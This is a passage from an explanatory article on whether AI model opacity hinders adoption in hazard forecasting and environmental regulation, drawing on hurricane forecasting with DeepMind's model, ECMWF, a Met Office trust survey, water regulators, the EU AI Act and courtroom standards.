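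Farajpoor and Narimani found explanation methods in 27 of the 137 hazard studies they reviewed, or about 20%. Only 16 studies reported any measure of uncertainty, and 52 said that their code was available. A 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence in environmental and Earth system sciences*, covered 575 papers on explainable AI from 2015 to 2023. According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, 1.2% of them, or about seven, had trust as a core aim. Many more claim that explanations increase trust.

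Outside environmental science, researchers have tested the link between explanation and trust more often. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies from many fields and found an average correlation of about 0.2. Explainability would therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust. The average covers very different studies, and a correlation can't show that explanations caused the trust.

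Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that displayed their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the footprints were calculated, but it did little to change their experience of the tool or their plans to use it. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company. Similarly, most of the 16 storm forecasters interviewed at the US National Weather Service trusted a new product more after learning who had developed it.

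Even the measurements of trust are unreliable. *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research in the environmental sciences, finds that what researchers mean by trust is persistently ambiguous, and that they do not consistently consider how it depends on the setting and changes over time. A questionnaire about a demonstration may therefore be a poor guide to what an agency will do in a real storm, and what agencies have already done is better evidence.

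### A black box in the hurricane forecast

The US National Hurricane Center issues the forecasts that coastal officials use to plan evacuations. In 2025 it began including an AI model from Google DeepMind in the guidance for its official forecasts, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). New hurricane models usually need years of refinement, but according to the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, this one was already among the best at predicting both the path and strength of storms by the end of its first season.

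The DeepMind model did well again the next year. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports verification data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The model had predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available guidance in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. Up to 6 September 2026, it also beat the center's official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and roughly matched the center's forecasts of storm strength. AFP reported in November 2026 that the center ranks the model among its best tools, and that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

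In October 2026, conventional models at first forecast that the storm Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the beginning. On 7 October the National Hurricane Center moved its official track east, but kept it west of DeepMind's average forecast, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later, Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, with winds of 105 mph.

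Within about a year of its introduction, a black-box model had a leading role in one of the highest-stakes forecasts that any government issues. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that opacity alone keeps agencies from using a model.

But conditions at the center make an opaque model easier to use. Forecasters see its output alongside many other kinds of guidance, and they write the forecast themselves. Each forecast can also be checked within days, and a season with a dozen storms produces hundreds of comparisons, so the center would soon drop a bad model.

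The official forecasts had larger track errors than the model, which suggests that forecasters gave it less weight than its record justified. Caution about a black box is one possible reason. Forecasters also avoid shifting a track back and forth between advisories, because people on the coast have to act on each one. And because forecasters can't know beforehand which model will be most accurate, they are usually safer with a blend. Researchers could tell these reasons apart by comparing how much weight forecasters give to a new AI model and to a new physics-based model with an equally good record.

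Differences among AI hurricane models also suggest that a model's track record matters more than its interpretability. Lowry (2026) explains in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that these models differ widely in quality, and that DeepMind's competitors did not all share its success. All of them are deep networks that nobody can interpret, so opacity can't be the reason for preferring one to another.

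### Two weather services, two decisions

ECMWF also runs a black-box model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in daily operations alongside its physics-based model. AIFS was trained on weather data going back to 1979. In 2025 Florence Rabier, then the centre's director-general, said that AIFS could outperform the best physics-based models in some areas, such as predicting tropical cyclone tracks, and was especially useful in combination with them.

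The same article calls the lack of transparency in AI models a significant barrier for some users. ECMWF had nevertheless put AIFS into operation, and much of the evidence it offers for the model comes from testing. For example, its researchers have found that the forecasts remain good when they remove one type of observation, as if a satellite had suddenly failed.

Another check compares accuracy with "activity", a measure of how much the forecast weather varies. A low activity score shows that a network has reduced its average error by smoothing out storms. Neither test requires anyone to understand how the network works internally. Dramsch, who works at ECMWF, describes explainability as one diagnostic tool among several and wants a trusted body, rather than an automated system, to make the final decision.

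The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, has been more cautious. It has long used machine learning in its forecasting, but in August 2026 its operational output still included no forecasts from purely AI models, according to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. It is developing an AI model called FastNet with the Alan Turing Institute and expects to blend AI forecasts with physics-based ones.

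The Met Office's stated reason for blending is that AI models don't yet fully capture the physics, so they may struggle with rare or extreme events. This concern is about untested conditions, and recent results on record heat have weakened it but not resolved it. The Met Office also lists explainable output as a priority and is developing methods to interpret its models' predictions. It doesn't cite opacity as the reason for keeping AI models out of its operational forecasts, though opacity may well be a factor.

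Procedure also takes time. The Met Office runs any upgrade in parallel with the existing system before it goes live, and would do so even if its staff fully understood the new model.

### A survey of 6,000 adults

The Met Office must also consider the public, because a warning is useful only if people act on it. After its Red Extreme Heat warning in June 2026, it found that 96% of people in the area knew about it and 97% of those had acted on it. The Met Office fears losing the public's trust if it moves to a method that people doubt.

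Its researchers therefore asked more than 6,000 UK adults about physics-based forecasts and about AI forecasts that they might receive in the future:

| | Physics-based | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very confident in the method | 30% | 11% |
| Confident in using the forecasts for decisions | About 80% | About 40% |
| Think the forecasts are, or would be, accurate | About 78% | About 45% |
| Don't know how accurate they are | Under 1% | About 20% |

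The first row comes from TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather forecast*, and the others come from the Met Office.

Part of the gap in perceived accuracy comes from people who had no opinion. Among those who had one, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, compared with about 79% for physics-based forecasts. Excluding people with no opinion reduces the gap from 33 percentage points to 23.

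Distrust of black boxes may not explain this gap, because few members of the public could follow a physics-based model either, yet most of them trust its forecasts. In the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, Edward Pope, who led the study, attributes the gap to "rational scepticism". People have decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones. If Pope is right, years of good forecasts should narrow the gap even if nobody explains the predictions. The researchers plan to repeat the survey, which will make it possible to check whether the gap narrows.

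### Water quality and ten obstacles

Water quality regulators have been slower than weather services to use learned models. In *Diving into AI?*, Borgomeo, Holmes and colleagues (2026), who include staff of England's Environment Agency and Drinking Water Inspectorate, found few AI tools that had moved from research to use by decision-makers. They drew on an April 2025 workshop in London with regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups.

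They support the common claim that opacity has slowed adoption more directly than anyone else here, calling the black-box nature of many models a "significant bottleneck" in regulated industries because regulators need clear procedures for deciding who is accountable. If an inspector targets one treatment works and ignores another, the operator will want to know why, and so will residents if inspections fall mainly on poor districts because the model has little data on them.

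Borgomeo and colleagues list uncertainty and explainability as just one of ten factors that affect adoption. They expect government rules and guidance to matter most, because regulators have to follow them. The other eight are public acceptance, the energy and water that data centres use, leadership, money, skilled staff, data, the security of outside software, and ethics and individual rights.

They describe data as one of the largest bottlenecks. North America and Europe produce 71% of the world's water-quality data from monitoring stations, and measurements of newer pollutants are scarce or missing. England is about to get far more data because a law that began to take effect in 2025 will require at least 40,000 new sensors near storm overflows and treatment works. Regulators elsewhere may have no long record for training any model, interpretable or not.

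Regulators will probably first use learned models where mistakes would do little harm. Borgomeo and colleagues expect them to start with tasks such as preparing reports after an extreme event. The Environment Agency is already piloting AI chatbots at some designated swimming sites, where visitors can scan a code and ask about the water. A chatbot is at least as opaque as a model that predicts pollution, but the agency can try it because it gives visitors information that is available anyway and doesn't decide whether to close the beach.

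To separate opacity from the other obstacles, suppose an agency could replace its black box with a readable model that makes exactly the same predictions:

| Obstacle | Would it remain? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Too few measurements | Yes | More monitoring |
| Untested extremes | Mostly, though an expert might see a curve level off too early | Tests on the largest past events |
| Lack of money or skilled staff | Yes | Funding and training |
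| Results that arrive too late | Yes | Faster data and processing |
| Vetting of outside software | Partly | Access to the code, security checks |
| Lack of public experience | Mostly | A record of good forecasts |
| Unclear accountability | Partly, since someone could give reasons but might still not know who is responsible | Rules on who answers for a decision |

Only the last few rows would change much. Late results are a separate problem that neither accuracy nor readability can solve. Farajpoor and Narimani point out that a map made after a flood can guide inspectors to damaged areas, but a warning has to arrive before the river peaks. The network may need only seconds to run, but collecting, correcting and checking the satellite data takes much longer.

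### Maps that wait decades for a test

Opacity probably matters more for landslide and flood zoning than for hurricanes, because evidence of a zoning map's accuracy accumulates slowly. Suppose a council's map gives each of 50 slopes a 1% chance of sliding in any year, when the true chance is 2%. The council would expect five landslides over ten years instead of the correct ten. But if the slopes fail independently, there is about a one-in-five chance of seven or fewer landslides, so a decade of records might not reveal the error.

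A council in this position can't wait to see whether the model's predictions hold. It can test the map on past landslides, but errors in the old surveys may also affect those tests. One of the few other checks is to read the model, or at least an accurate explanation of it. In Christchurch, this check exposed a model that treated stronger shaking as a sign of safety. Zoning also affects individual homeowners, who can demand reasons and go to court.

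Conservation has a similar problem, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a reserve is in the right place. In wildfire management, the wait depends on the model's task. Managers can check forecasts of fire danger every summer, but they may wait decades for a fire to reach a spot where a model recommended thinning the forest.

Opacity may be a greater obstacle where a model can't quickly build a track record and someone has to justify each decision. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the common one, but it is still mostly an inference. Borgomeo and colleagues describe the bottleneck in general terms and don't name a regulator that rejected an accurate model because nobody could interpret it. The best evidence would come from agencies that had the option of using opaque models. A researcher could ask them which models they rejected and why, then check their reasons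 against the records of the decisions.

### Reasons for a decision

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives some people a right to an explanation. It puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, most of which it lists in an annex. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and state each system's accuracy.

The list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and systems that set priorities for sending out emergency services. A network that keeps the pressure in a water main safe would therefore probably count as high-risk, as would one that decides which of two fires gets the first engine. The list doesn't mention weather forecasts, flood warnings or hazard maps, so a network that predicts a river's flow would normally fall outside it.

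When a decision based on a listed system seriously affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act excludes infrastructure safety components from this right, so the right wouldn't cover the water main. Where the right applies, an agency might satisfy it without explaining how each input affected the network's output. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The Act therefore probably doesn't explain why hazard agencies have been slow to use learned models, except perhaps where they held back in anticipation of it.

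Opacity causes a different problem in court, where a lawyer can question an expert witness about the method behind an opinion. For example, an insurer and a homeowner may disagree about whether hail fell on a particular roof, and companies sell reports that use an algorithm to answer this. According to the Association of Certified Meteorologists' *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, such evidence arguably fails US legal standards when it comes largely from proprietary algorithms that the expert can't reasonably explain.

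The association accepts that meteorologists may use AI tools, but says they should independently validate the output in each piece of work, be able to explain how they judged its reliability, and form an opinion that is entirely their own. It would not let an expert rely solely on AI output that no meteorologist had interpreted and scrutinised.

The statement is a professional association's position, not a court ruling, and it protects the role of the association's own profession. The association also complains that many courts have traditionally accepted this kind of evidence, which suggests that the law has not kept black boxes out.

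The legal standard that the association cites doesn't clearly require a readable model. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable. They may consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. An opaque model with a published error rate could meet these criteria better than a simple formula that nobody has checked.

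A secret model would do worse, since the other side can't test it. The association complains about both secrecy and a lack of explanation. A company could end the secrecy by publishing its model. An expert could then report how often the model had been wrong about hail, even if neither the company nor the expert could explain why it was wrong about a particular roof.

### Who writes the standards?

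International standards could change what agencies ask for. Three UN bodies, responsible for telecommunications, weather and the environment, set up the working group whose projects Dramsch and colleagues surveyed. Its UN-backed successor, the Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards through AI Solutions, is doing preparatory work for international standards on AI in disaster management, according to Fraunhofer HHI, which coordinates it. Monique Kuglitsch, one of the paper's lead authors, chairs the initiative, and Dramsch co-chairs its group on modelling, so their recommendations may influence the standards.

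Some governments have started with simpler measures. Dutch public bodies can list the algorithms they use in a public register, and Australia has set requirements for how its agencies use AI. People can learn from a register that a model played a part in a decision and whom to ask about it. This helps with accountability even when the model remains a black box.

A standard requiring explanations would probably produce many more of them, since developers of hazard models already supply them when the people paying insist. It wouldn't necessarily improve decisions, because a developer could meet it with a heatmap that looks plausible but doesn't reflect how the model made its prediction.

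Farajpoor and Narimani propose starting from the decision instead. The developer first states who will act on the output, what they will do and what information they will have at that moment. The developer then tests the model under the change most likely to make it fail, such as a new river basin or the loss of a satellite, and compares it with a good simpler model. The developer reports missed events, false alarms, the reliability of the probabilities and the total delay. Explanations belong in this scheme when they answer a specific question, such as whether the model relies on an implausible feature. A flood agency could ask any supplier for all of this without waiting for an international standard.
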